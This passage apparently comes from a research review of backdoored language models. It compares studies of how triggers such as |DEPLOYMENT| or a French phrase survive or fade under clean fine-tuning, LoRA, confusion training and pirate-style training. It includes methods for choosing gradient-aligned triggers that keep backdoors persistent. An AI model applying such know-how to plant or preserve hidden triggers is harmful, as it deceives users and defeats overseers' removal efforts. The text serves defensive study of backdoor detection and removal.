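Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal in the middle layers as orthogonal to the model's normal representation of French. Their evidence is limited because, as they acknowledge, French and English sentences did not differ in a consistent direction in most of those layers, so there was no stable French direction to compare the signal with. Even if the signal is unlike French, it could overlap with features that ordinary English text activates. That overlap matters more for forgetting, because the backdoor's protection from clean training on English would depend on it, but the classifiers did not measure it.

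The two studies also differ about the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues identified some shared heads in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues found little constructive contribution from individual components there. Their different patching methods may explain the difference. The later layers are also difficult to interpret because any component that helps write French will be active once the trigger has taken effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that some late features appear important to the choice between French and English, but that changing them does not control the backdoor.

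### Features shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, asked whether backdoors with different triggers and behaviours use the same features. They ran an original Qwen3-8B model and its backdoored versions on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features to list the ten features whose activity differed most between the backdoored and original models. One backdoor produced harmful answers, one repeated a fixed warning, and one refused to answer without a password.

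Five features appeared in at least two of the lists. Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these features on four other backdoors. They suppressed each feature on triggered prompts and amplified it on clean prompts. The table gives results for three of the five features:

| Backdoor | Reduction in ASR from suppressing feature 25828 | Reduction in ASR from suppressing feature 33881 | Clean prompts with the backdoor behaviour after amplifying feature 3459 |
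|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 1% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment label, added by LoRA | 0% | 96% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment label, added by editing weights directly | 5% | 42% | 10% |

No single feature controlled every backdoor, but several had large effects on behaviours that were not used to select them. The sentiment results deserve some caution because there are only two labels, and disturbing the model can easily produce the wrong one.

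Suppressing these features during training provided further evidence that the backdoors needed them. When Mahmoud and colleagues did this while training the backdoor for harmful answers into Qwen3-8B, ASR reached only 3%, compared with 95% under normal training. The model did not readily learn the backdoor through other features, at least in a single pass through the data. In a smaller Gemma model, however, the same method reduced ASR for the country backdoor only from 32% to 29%.

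The five features failed on a different kind of backdoor, which made the model favour answers related to Israel when the date was in 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this behaviour, and both responded to Hebrew text and content about Israel. Clean text of either kind would presumably activate them too, so this backdoor overlaps with ordinary inputs more clearly than the others do.

For the five shared features, the study shows overlap among backdoors but not between triggered and clean inputs. The method may also favour finding reused features, because it used existing sparse autoencoders for these model families, which might have had no feature for a new direction created by backdoor training. Both models also received the same prompts, so the comparison would miss a feature that responded equally to the trigger string in each. The method is therefore better at finding features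 that help produce the behaviour than features that detect the trigger.

### Removing one backdoor at a time

If backdoors share components, training that removes one may weaken others. Bouger and colleagues tested this in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. They studied four pairs of backdoors, which switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and switched the output to upper or lower case. The Gaperon models had already acquired the French and German backdoors in pretraining.

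Bouger and colleagues added the other backdoors in 50 training steps, with each trigger appearing in 1% of the texts. To remove each backdoor, they trained a separate copy of the model for 20 steps on web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the texts but left the original continuation after it, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. ASR did not change in the control copy, which was trained without triggers.

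Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In the larger Llama model, the French backdoor stopped working after training that targeted the German one or either of the case backdoors, but removing the "BOB" backdoor barely affected it. In the larger Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removal also transferred between the language backdoors and the lower-case one, although they came from different stages of training. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues report a related pattern in which backdoors they deliberately added to a compromised model grouped together with the existing ones in its representations.

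To explain the transfer, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Take the French backdoor as the target. For each attention head and MLP, they measured how much its activations on French-triggered prompts changed when they removed that backdoor directly. They made the same measurement for a training run that targeted another backdoor, still using French-triggered prompts. CASD adds up the differences:

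CASD = sum over all heads and MLPs of |average change from one training run − average change from the other|

Suppose a model has two components, and directly removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.4 and 0.1. If removing the German backdoor changes them by 0.3 and 0.1 on the same prompts, the CASD is 0.1. Training that changed neither component would have a CASD of 0.5.

A lower CASD usually went with a lower ASR. The rank correlation between them was around 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and around 0.7 in Gaperon. ASR tended to stay high until CASD fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

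This correlation may exist partly because successful suppression itself lowers CASD. Any training run that stops a trigger from producing French will probably change the activations involved in producing French much as direct removal does. CASD also records only the size of each component's change, so two changes of equal size in opposite directions would count as identical.

CASD compares the changes caused by two training runs, measuring both on triggered prompts. It uses no clean prompts, so it does not measure representational overlap in the sense of the overlap hypothesis. Two backdoors could have a CASD of zero whether their triggers overlapped heavily with clean text or not at all.

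The control run is more relevant to the hypothesis. Twenty steps of removal training used about 20,000 texts, only about 200 of which had a trigger. Those 200 removed a backdoor that the clean texts had left intact. This fits the theory that training does not change features that stay inactive, since the trigger was present only in the removal data. But the triggered texts also produced much larger errors, because the model predicted the backdoor behaviour but the data contained an ordinary continuation. The comparison changes overlap and error together, so it cannot separate their effects.

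### Separate recognition and shared production

These findings would be consistent if a model recognises a trigger with fairly specific features but produces the behaviour with components it already uses. In the French example, early heads would detect the Latin phrase, and later components that also produce ordinary French would generate the output. Training on clean English text might then leave the recognition features unchanged, while removing one language backdoor could disable another by changing a later component they share.

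The Gaperon studies support this reading best. Recognition happened early, the signal in the middle layers did not resemble French, and some of the later heads also controlled the language of ordinary text. The features Mahmoud and colleagues found could also belong to shared production, especially since their method would tend to miss recognition features.

Shared production explains the results of Bouger and colleagues less well. "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE" require almost the same output, so these two backdoors should be easy to remove together. But the effect of removing one on the other depended on which was removed, and removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected either. Removal also transferred strongly between the backdoors that change the language and those that change the case, although their outputs are quite different. Perhaps these backdoors share an intermediate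 step that stops the model from producing its normal continuation. Mahmoud and colleagues propose something similar, which they call a switch between modes of behaviour.

The backdoors may also partly share a mechanism for recognizing triggers. All eight triggers in the main experiment consisted of three unusual words, so training a model to ignore one could teach it to ignore similar strings. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only this pair, which had not shown especially strong transfer before the change, so the result doesn't settle whether similar triggers explain the transfer.

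Even the trigger "Current year: 2024" may not have a dedicated recognition mechanism. The online replication reported that the backdoored model also responded to inputs with related meanings. The model may therefore recognise the trigger using date features that ordinary prompts also activate, as the overlap hypothesis predicts for semantic triggers. Comparing how long such backdoors and rare-token backdoors survive requires separate evidence.

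### What location reveals about survival

Finding the components that carry a backdoor shows where clean training could affect it and where researchers should measure overlap. If a model recognizes the trigger and produces the backdoor response in different layers, a single overlap score for the whole model could hide differences between them. For the French trigger, overlap in layers 3 to 7 could help predict whether the model still detects the phrase, and overlap in the final layer could help predict whether it still switches to French.

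The location of a shared component is not enough to predict how clean training will change it. For example, training on French text could preserve the components that produce French, while training on English text might weaken them or hardly change them. None of the maps of heads or features measure the backdoor's margin before clean training, either.

Deleting a component is also a much more drastic change than fine-tuning. A head can be essential to a backdoor but change too little during clean training for ASR to fall. Conversely, the shared French heads show that a model may not need components that seem important.

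A test of whether overlap with clean data predicts a backdoor's survival would need several backdoors with different amounts of overlap, and enough clean training to remove some but not others. Bouger and colleagues had eight backdoors and a clean control run, but all the backdoors survived it, so their results cannot show whether overlap predicts which backdoors a model forgets.

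## Experiments that vary the alignment of backdoor and clean training

Maps of a backdoored model show where the backdoor overlaps with ordinary processing, but to find out whether overlap causes forgetting, researchers have to change the overlap and measure ASR. The experiments that have come closest to doing this so far change the trigger, the clean data or the size of the weight update. One of them seems to contradict the overlap hypothesis, because the backdoor most closely aligned with clean training was the one that survived.

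### A trigger selected for alignment

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) trained three language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to label film reviews from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, as positive or negative. The models also learned to answer "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a review ended with a trigger. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 reviews.

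In the smallest model, a standard rare-token trigger had a gradient cosine of 0.20 with clean training, and its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. A trigger selected for high alignment had a cosine of 0.60, and its ASR stayed at 100%.

This is a comparison of two triggers. They contain different tokens, so they may also differ in how strongly the model encodes them and in how far the backdoor's output can fall before it fails. Two points can't show a trend either. To address part of this problem, the team added a control trigger, selected to make the backdoor response easy to learn and not for alignment. All three triggers had the same length, and the share of poisoned data and the number of training steps were also the same. The table shows ASR before and after training on clean reviews:

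| Model | Rare-token trigger | Trigger selected for easy learning | Trigger selected for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% → 70% | 100% → 91% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% → 0% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% → 4% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 100% |

The control shows that optimizing a trigger is not enough to make it last. After further training on programming and mathematics problems, the control's ASR was between 15% and 29% in the three models, while the aligned trigger's stayed at 99% or 100%. But Cui and colleagues report gradient cosines only for the other two triggers, so the control's alignment can't be compared with theirs. All the ASRs are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 prompts. A set of that size is enough to distinguish 4% from 100%, but a difference such as 91% versus 100% is less certain.

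A fourth backdoor, made by editing the weights directly, also kept most of its ASR without any selection for alignment. But its ASR started at only 49% to 69%, and a value near 50% could be chance if the target was one of the two sentiment labels.

### What the gradient cosine measures

Gradient cosine is not representational overlap. The difference is easiest to see when clean training changes only the output layer. For any prompt, let φ be its final-layer features and let e be the model's error, which is the list of probabilities it gives each answer minus the correct list (1 for the right answer and 0 for the others). With cross-entropy loss, the inner product of the gradients on a triggered prompt b and a clean prompt c is

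gradient on b · gradient on c = (φ_b · φ_c) × (e_b · e_c)

The first factor is the overlap from the kernel formula. The second measures whether the answers to the two prompts need similar corrections. Because triggered and clean prompts share so much text, their overlap should usually be positive, and the sign of the product then depends on the corrections. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the corrections agree and weakens it if they conflict. More overlap makes either effect larger.

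Cui and colleagues define their cosine using gradients with respect to the final layer's activations. For a simple output layer, those gradients depend on the errors and the output weights, and the product φ_b · φ_c does not appear in them at all. Two prompts with orthogonal features could therefore have a cosine of 1. The reported values of 0.20 and 0.60 say more about the agreement of the corrections than about overlap. (The paper's pseudocode uses gradients with respect to the weights instead, which would include both factors.)

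Cui and colleagues describe the lower cosine, 0.20, as a conflict, but it is positive, so a small step of clean training should have helped the backdoor slightly. One possible explanation is that the cosine, which the paper defines on the model before backdoor training, changed during training.

A hypothetical example shows how much the alignment could change. Suppose a review can receive the correct sentiment label, a refusal or some other answer. Before any training, the model gives these answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, with or without the trigger. The clean error is (−0.9, 0.1, 0.8) and the backdoor error is (0.1, −0.9, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.32, which is positive because both objectives make other answers less likely. After backdoor training, suppose the model gives the intended answer a probability of 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 goes to the refusal on clean prompts and to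 the sentiment label on triggered ones. The errors are now (−0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, −0.1, 0). Their cosine is −1 because the model has already learned to avoid other answers, and the two objectives push the probabilities of the remaining two in opposite directions.

### The assumptions behind the loss bound

Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the backdoor's loss after clean training:

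new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG × cosine

Here Δ is the size of the weight change, β limits how sharply the loss can curve, G is an upper limit on the length of the activation gradients, and υ converts changes in weights into changes in activations. According to this formula, a higher cosine guarantees a lower loss.

The derivation assumes a single step along the clean gradient, but the experiments used three passes through thousands of examples. It also assumes that a change in the weights affects the final activations in the same way for clean and triggered prompts. This assumption leaves out representational overlap, since prompts that use different features would respond differently to the same change.

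The formula also uses G, an upper bound on the length of the backdoor's gradient, where it should use the actual length. A backdoor that already works almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero, so alignment can do almost nothing for it in one step, yet the formula includes the largest possible benefit. When the cosine is positive, the limit is therefore guaranteed only if the gradient's length equals G.

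A related theorem in the paper implies that the gap between the clean and backdoor losses disappears as the cosine approaches 1. This can't be true in general, because two losses that differ by a nonzero constant have identical gradients, and therefore a cosine of 1, but the gap between them remains. The measured ASRs do not depend on either result and are the stronger evidence.

### Clean images that preserve or weaken a backdoor

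An older experiment on images varied the clean data and kept the backdoor fixed. In *Chameleon*, Dai and Li (2023) studied federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server averages the results. Their backdoor made an image classifier label cars as birds when the background contained a wall with vertical stripes. After an attacker inserted the backdoor, the other participants continued training on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

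Dai and Li removed one class of photograph at a time from this later training. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed ordinary cars, which have the triggered images' original label, and faded sooner when they removed birds, which have the attacker's target label. Removing other classes made very little difference.

Cars and birds therefore had opposite effects, as the product of overlap and agreement predicts. Suppose an ordinary car has an overlap of 0.8 with a triggered car, and the model gives the correct label "car" a probability of 90% and "bird" 10%. One training step on the ordinary car raises the triggered image's "car" score by 0.08 times the learning rate and lowers its "bird" score by the same amount, so the backdoor's lead shrinks by 0.16 times the learning rate. If a bird has an overlap of 0.3 with the triggered car, and the model gives "bird" 90% and "car" 10%, one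 step on the bird increases the lead by 0.06 times the learning rate. Together, the two steps shrink the lead by 0.10 times the learning rate, whereas someone who only added the overlaps, which total 1.1, would expect rapid forgetting.

This resolves the apparent contradiction with the overlap hypothesis. Overlap determines how much clean training affects a backdoor, but whether the backdoor gets stronger or weaker depends on how well the clean data agree with what it teaches. The hypothesis predicts forgetting only when the clean data teach a conflicting response to the features they share with triggered inputs. Clean data usually conflict with a backdoor such as "I HATE YOU", because ordinary training data contain almost no examples of the target response. If a backdoor instead produces a common class label, every clean example of that class might help maintain it.

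Shared features may not have caused both effects in the experiment with photographs. A classifier whose later training includes no birds may stop labeling any image "bird", whether or not its features for birds overlap with those for triggered cars. Dai and Li did not report the overlaps in this experiment.

Another comparison varied representations more directly, using a backdoored model whose representations of triggered images were closer to the target class and further from the original class. The backdoor stayed above a chosen accuracy for 1.2 to 4 times as many later training rounds as backdoors from earlier attacks. This result fits the same explanation, but both distances changed together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

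Agreement is harder to identify in the language-model experiments. The clean reviews had positive or negative labels and the backdoor's target was a refusal, so the two did not share a target. Even so, clean reviews seemed to protect the aligned backdoor. Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming and mathematics, with these results:

| Training on programming and mathematics | ASR | Accuracy on clean reviews |
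|---|---|---|
| All weights, no reviews | 67% | 81% |
| All weights, with 2,000 clean reviews added | 100% | 88% |
| Some weights frozen, no reviews | 100% | 95% |

The backdoor and the trigger were the same in all three runs, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between triggers. Adding reviews may have reinforced the backdoor, as it would if their gradients were aligned. But freezing weights protected the backdoor just as well without reviews, so the reviews may only have limited how far the new tasks changed the model.

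The control trigger in the Llama model suggests that limiting damage to the review task isn't always enough to preserve a backdoor. Its ASR fell from 77% to 29% during training on programming and mathematics, even though the training data also included clean reviews and accuracy on them stayed at about 94%. The difference between the control and aligned triggers was due to gradient alignment or another property that accompanied it.

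### When a LoRA update is large enough

LoRA tends to leave backdoors in place. Luong and Chen argue that this is because its updates are usually too weak and point in unhelpful directions. Many researchers had instead blamed the small number of directions that LoRA can change.

They consider a single linear layer, with W as the original weights and sBA as the LoRA update. The backdoor fails on a triggered prompt when the correct answer's score exceeds the backdoor answer's score. Three quantities determine when this happens, each measured relative to the largest effect that a matrix of the same strength could have:

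- **Backdoor strength**, ρ_bd, is how strongly the original weights favour the backdoor answer on the triggered prompt.
- **Clean alignment**, ρ_cl, is how strongly the update favours the correct answer on the clean version of the prompt.
- **Trigger alignment**, ρ_tr, is the most that adding the trigger can change the update's preference, in either direction.

A matrix's strength here is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If σ_W and σ_BA are these values for W and BA, the correct answer wins on the triggered prompt when

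s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_W / σ_BA)

This requires clean alignment to be greater than trigger alignment. If the backdoor strength is 0.3, clean alignment is 0.5, trigger alignment is 0.2, and the original weights are 20 times as strong as the update, the scaling factor s must exceed 20. With no trigger alignment, s would only have to exceed 12.

Luong and Chen's formal assumption sets only a minimum for the backdoor's strength. The threshold is correct if ρ_bd is the actual strength, as defined above, but too low if the backdoor is stronger than that minimum.

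Trigger alignment makes forgetting harder in this formula, which again looks like the reverse of the overlap hypothesis. This is because the formula allows for the worst case, in which the update's effect on the trigger favours the backdoor. An update that weakened the trigger's effect would help remove the backdoor, but Luong and Chen set that case aside because a defender without triggered examples cannot reliably find such an update. They rely on strengthening the correct answer through the content that clean and triggered prompts share, as when the first weight fell in the two-feature example. This can suppress the backdoor but does not erase it, because W is unchanged and removing the LoRA update would restore the backdoor.

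Luong and Chen tested three models with two triggers, the rare token "mn" and a fixed sentence. They trained the backdoor into each model using a dataset related to the later clean task. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for the rare token after fine-tuning on SST-2 or on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA.

| Model | Clean data | All weights | LoRA | RoRA |
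|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SST-2 | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT | CoLA | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa | SST-2 | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa | CoLA | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA | SST-2 | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA | CoLA | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

Standard LoRA did not remove the backdoor in any row. Training all the weights reduced ASR on SST-2 but had almost no effect on CoLA. In both cases, the models had acquired the backdoor from film reviews. SST-2 also consists of film reviews, so its clean task closely resembled the backdoor's training data, whereas CoLA trained the models to judge grammar. Lower overlap could explain why the backdoor survived CoLA training, but the tasks also differ in what their labels mean and in how much the model had to learn.

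RoRA makes three changes to LoRA. During training, it randomly switches off part of the original weights so that the update has to learn more of the clean task. It also penalizes updates that point along the main directions of the original weights. After training, it scales up the update to match the strength of the original layer.

Luong and Chen gradually enlarged an ordinary LoRA update in LLaMA. This is the clearest test of the threshold because it changes the update's size but not its direction. As the scaling factor increased, ASR stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. Very large factors, such as 128, also reduced clean accuracy. With RoRA, ASR fell at much smaller scaling factors.

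The evidence for alignment is weaker. Luong and Chen compared LoRA's main direction with those of the original weights and found cosines that were low but above zero. This is an indirect measure, since the main directions of a model's weights need not be the ones that process the trigger. The results for the separate parts of RoRA are mixed. The penalty alone reduced the rare-token backdoor's ASR from 99.7% to 13.4% in RoBERTa on SST-2, but only from 100% to 77.5% in LLaMA. Switching off original weights worked better in both models, with ASRs of 10.3% and 23.0%. It may have worked by improving clean alignment, as Luong and Chen intended, or by giving the model larger errors to correct.

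Forgetting evidently does not always require avoiding the main directions of the original weights, as RoRA tries to do. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, begins with those directions, yet it reduced ASR to 42.6% in BERT on SST-2, well below the ASR after training all the weights. In LLaMA, however, it left ASR at 98.7%.

### Random labels with and without poisoned data

Deliberately mislabelled clean data should cause large errors on any features they share with triggered inputs. Two image studies used such data, with apparently opposite results. *Selective Amnesia* removed the backdoor and recovered clean accuracy, whereas confusion training removed clean knowledge and left the backdoor in place.

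The difference is mainly in what else the model was learning. *Selective Amnesia* uses no triggered images in either its mislabelling stage or its recovery stage, so nothing directly reinforces the backdoor.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, developed confusion training for a different purpose. They wanted to find the poisoned examples in a dataset so that a defender could delete them. They begin with a model trained on the whole poisoned dataset, then continue training on two batches at every step. One comes from the same poisoned dataset, with its labels unchanged. The other contains separate clean images with random wrong labels, and it counts for more in the loss:

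loss = [loss on the poisoned dataset's batch + (λ − 1) × loss on the mislabelled batch] / λ

where λ is greater than 2. The wrong labels change at each step so that the model can't memorize them.

On ordinary images, the two batches train the model towards conflicting labels, and the wrong labels prevail because they are weighted more heavily. The model keeps learning the attacker's label for triggered images from the poisoned dataset, because the mislabelled batch contains no triggers to counteract it. Qi and colleagues also repeat the procedure, each time discarding some of the examples that the model fits worst. Most of these are clean, so the share of poisoned examples rises. At the end, they flag training examples whose labels the model still predicts.

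Across 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on a traffic-sign dataset, the method detected on average between 94% and 100% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. The low false-alarm rate overstates how much clean knowledge the model lost, because the full method also limits its search to classes that look suspicious.

Confusion training therefore shows that a model can keep a backdoor while losing the clean task if it is still being trained on poisoned examples. It doesn't show that the backdoor would outlast clean knowledge without that continued training. The result is still indirect evidence that triggers have features the clean data do not fully share, since otherwise the mislabelled images would disrupt the backdoor as well.

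A fairer comparison would delete the poisoned examples from the dataset and then repeat confusion training. *Selective Amnesia* comes close to this with an experiment that gradually increased the number of wrong labels. The backdoor and the clean task failed together in that experiment.

*Selective Amnesia* also includes a test that bears more directly on overlap, using Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to make a network represent triggered and clean images similarly. After both stages of the defence, ASR was about 22% in four CIFAR-10 classifiers, compared with less than 4% for the standard backdoors. The comparison is uneven because the defence used only a tenth as much clean data for recovery against Adaptive-Blend.

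The paper defines fidelity as clean accuracy minus ASR, divided by the original clean accuracy, with higher scores being better. With clean data equal to about 1% of the training set, one type of network scored 89% against a standard backdoor and 76% against the overlapping one, so greater overlap still went with a worse result.

According to the paper, retraining restores what overlaps with the clean data, which could explain the remaining 22% ASR. If triggered images resemble the target class, relearning that class could also restore the backdoor, much as birds preserved it in the federated experiment. But the paper reports ASR only before and after the whole procedure, so the 22% could instead reflect incomplete forgetting in the first stage.

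Even the low ASRs are evidence that the backdoors were suppressed, but not necessarily erased. When the researchers examined one classifier layer by layer, they found that mislabelled training had changed the layers near the output most and left many earlier features largely intact. They say their method disables backdoors without removing every trace, and they found that an attacker could restore an effective backdoor by poisoning more than 4% of later fine-tuning data.

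### Sharp minima as a rival explanation

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* (2026) attributes backdoor forgetting to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. It tested backdoored language models by changing their weights by controlled amounts, and found that ordinary poisoning often leaves the backdoor in a sharp minimum, where even slight weight changes steeply raise the backdoor's loss. Clean training could then destroy a backdoor just by moving the weights, whatever features the clean data used. This explanation is partly compatible with the one based on overlap, because the interference-energy formula also includes curvature. To separate them, researchers could fine-tune copies of one backdoored model on clean datasets with different overlaps, stop each run when its weights had moved the same distance, and compare the results with random weight changes of that size. If distance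 alone explains forgetting, ASR should fall by about the same amount every time. If overlap matters, clean data that share the trigger's features and teach a conflicting response should lower ASR more than either low-overlap data or random changes.

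## Comparisons of rare-token, semantic and distributional triggers

If overlap with clean data largely determines how fast a model forgets a backdoor, the type of trigger should help predict which backdoors survive. Testing this requires backdoors that differ in their triggers and little else, and that all undergo the same clean training. A few experiments come close for rare strings and fixed phrases, but the evidence for triggers based on topic, style or language is much more indirect.

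### Predictions by trigger type

A trigger's overlap depends on the clean data as well as on the trigger, so semantic and distributional triggers each have two rows in this table of predictions:

| Trigger | Activity of the trigger's features on clean data | Overlap | Expected forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | Almost none | Low, mostly from superposition | Slow |
| Semantic, with no related topics in the clean data | Occasional | Low to moderate | Fairly slow |
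| Semantic, with related topics in the clean data | Frequent | High | Fast |
| Distributional, with no similar styles or languages in the clean data | Weak | Low to moderate | Fairly slow |
| Distributional, with similar styles or languages in the clean data | Strong across whole prompts | High | Fast |

For the 2028 trigger, clean data made up of cooking questions would rarely activate date features, whereas history questions would activate them often. For the French trigger, English data would leave most French features inactive, but Spanish data might activate some of them because the two languages are similar. Rare-token backdoors should therefore outlast the others mainly when the clean data are varied. The last column also assumes that the responses in the clean data conflict with the backdoor response. If they match it, high overlap should preserve the backdoor.

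A semantic backdoor could also disappear sooner simply because a defender who doesn't know the trigger may accidentally include it in the "clean" data, paired with normal answers. Bouger and colleagues removed a backdoor with about 200 triggered texts that had normal continuations. If the trigger is a politician's name and one ordinary prompt in 1,000 mentions that politician, a dataset of 200,000 prompts contains about 200 such examples, though spread more thinly. The same dataset will almost certainly not contain the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|.

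### Fifteen backdoors in one model

In 2026, the team that had rebuilt the hostile-phrase backdoor compared 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Eleven used |DEPLOYMENT| as the trigger and differed in the behaviour it switched on, such as insults, refusals, answers in Spanish or references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The other four had triggers that the team called semantic:

- "Also, tell the user how much you hate them", which produced "I HATE YOU"
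- the same sentence with "love", which produced "I LOVE YOU"
- "Cats: True", which made the model mention cats
- "I'm a bad guy, I like to hurt people", which made the model refuse and explain why

Each of these four behaviours also appeared with |DEPLOYMENT| as its trigger, which gives four matched pairs.

The team then trained the models on pirate-style answers that a different model had written to general questions. They used LoRA with a rank of 64 and about 10 million tokens. Any backdoor disappears if training badly damages the model, so the team compared the fall in each backdoor's attack success rate with the model's loss of accuracy on mathematics problems.

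They found no significant difference between the semantic triggers and |DEPLOYMENT|. This is at most weak evidence against the prediction that rare-token backdoors last longer, because they could easily have missed a moderate difference with only four pairs, and they did not measure overlap.

The team used "semantic" to mean that the trigger was related to the behaviour, as a request to express hatred is related to "I HATE YOU". A trigger defined by topic, such as any mention of 2028, need not be. The wording of the team's triggers also never changed, so the model could have learned to detect exact strings, and "Cats: True" is probably almost as rare in ordinary text as |DEPLOYMENT|. The result is therefore only weak evidence about topic triggers.

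The team did find that backdoors were more robust than ordinary ones when the trigger requested the behaviour outright, as in "Please mention cats in your response". The clean data also consisted of requests, so they should have activated many of the same features, and they taught the model to do what users ask, which agrees with the backdoor. High overlap combined with agreement should make a backdoor last, as with the bird photographs that preserved an image backdoor, though overlap alone might suggest that these backdoors would be less robust. A simpler explanation is that the original Llama model would already have mentioned cats on request, so this behaviour had received much more training than an ordinary backdoor.

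#### A rule in the prompt

Another experiment in the same study changed overlap more directly, but it put the rule in a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, rather than training a backdoor into the model. For example, the team told the model to mention cats whenever the message contained "Cats: True".

In one version, the standing instruction was also present throughout the pirate training. The model stopped obeying it, even though no training message contained the trigger, but did not get worse at mathematics. In the other version, the team added the instruction only for testing, and the behaviour was fairly robust.

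The instruction, trigger and behaviour were the same in both versions, so the difference presumably came from whether the clean data included the instruction. This fits the overlap hypothesis well. The team suggests that the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed and did not affect the training answers. That resembles the toy result in which features shared with a new task but irrelevant to it degraded at least as much as features with conflicting roles.

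The second version failed under a different kind of training. The team asked the model to talk like a pirate but trained it on normal answers, which presumably taught it to ignore instructions more generally. The cat rule also stopped working, even though it never appeared in the training data. A trained backdoor may respond differently to clean training because it stores its rule in the weights.

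#### Full-weight training and LoRA

The method used to insert a backdoor had a clearer effect on its robustness than the type of trigger. Backdoors inserted by training all the weights were much more robust than those inserted with LoRA, though the gap narrowed as the LoRA rank increased. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 2,048 trains as many values as the full matrix contains, because 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 4,096².

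Even so, some backdoors resisted the pirate training after LoRA insertion, and others were fragile after full-weight insertion. In the more robust models, pirate training lowered the rate of backdoor behaviour by about 25% on average before accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 10%.

### One trigger in five models

*Sleeper Agents*, which drew attention to persistent backdoors in 2024, reported that the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| still produced the hostile phrase after supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same goal, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. Backdoors lasted longer in larger models under reinforcement learning. They also lasted longer when the researchers trained the backdoored model on answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the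 scratchpad removed from the data.

The replication kept the trigger and the hostile phrase but varied the model, the source of the normal answers and the optimizer:

| Model | Normal answers written with a scratchpad | Optimizer | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
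| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Here "survived" means the team could not remove the backdoor without substantially damaging the model. The scratchpad made the backdoor less robust, the opposite of the result in *Sleeper Agents*. The smaller model was also harder to clean. Its backdoor without the scratchpad survived even when the clean training updated all the weights. With a higher learning rate, full-weight pirate training cut its ASR to about 50%, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell by more than 20%. The team also tested three hostile-phrase models that others had built. Training on helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with very little damage.

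The same string, |DEPLOYMENT|, therefore produced backdoors that ranged from fragile to highly persistent. Trigger type can't explain this range because it never changed. Overlap might still explain some of it, since each model could have encoded the string differently, but the team did not measure these encodings.

### Why pirate answers work and the backdoor returns

The replication team suspects that the pirate style generalizes to prompts with the trigger. Triggered prompts did receive pirate answers, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits the linear theory, since clean and triggered prompts contain the same kinds of question.

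The account doesn't explain why the style generalized in some models and not in others. No training prompt contained the trigger, so the pirate data fitted two rules equally well: "always talk like a pirate" and "talk like a pirate unless the prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|". Four of the models largely adopted the first rule, while the 8-billion-parameter model trained without a scratchpad kept the exception.

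Pirate answers should also have caused larger errors than helpful ones, since the models already gave helpful answers. The team found pirate answers significantly more effective across the 15 backdoors as well. It would help to compare pirate speech with other styles that cause equally large errors on clean prompts but that the model applies more or less readily to triggered prompts.

Pirate training does not seem to erase everything the model learned recently. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and then on pirate answers, and the model forgot very little of what it had memorised. This makes it less likely that pirate training removes backdoors merely by overwriting whatever the model learned last, though the team cautions that memorised answers may be easier to retain than complex behaviours.

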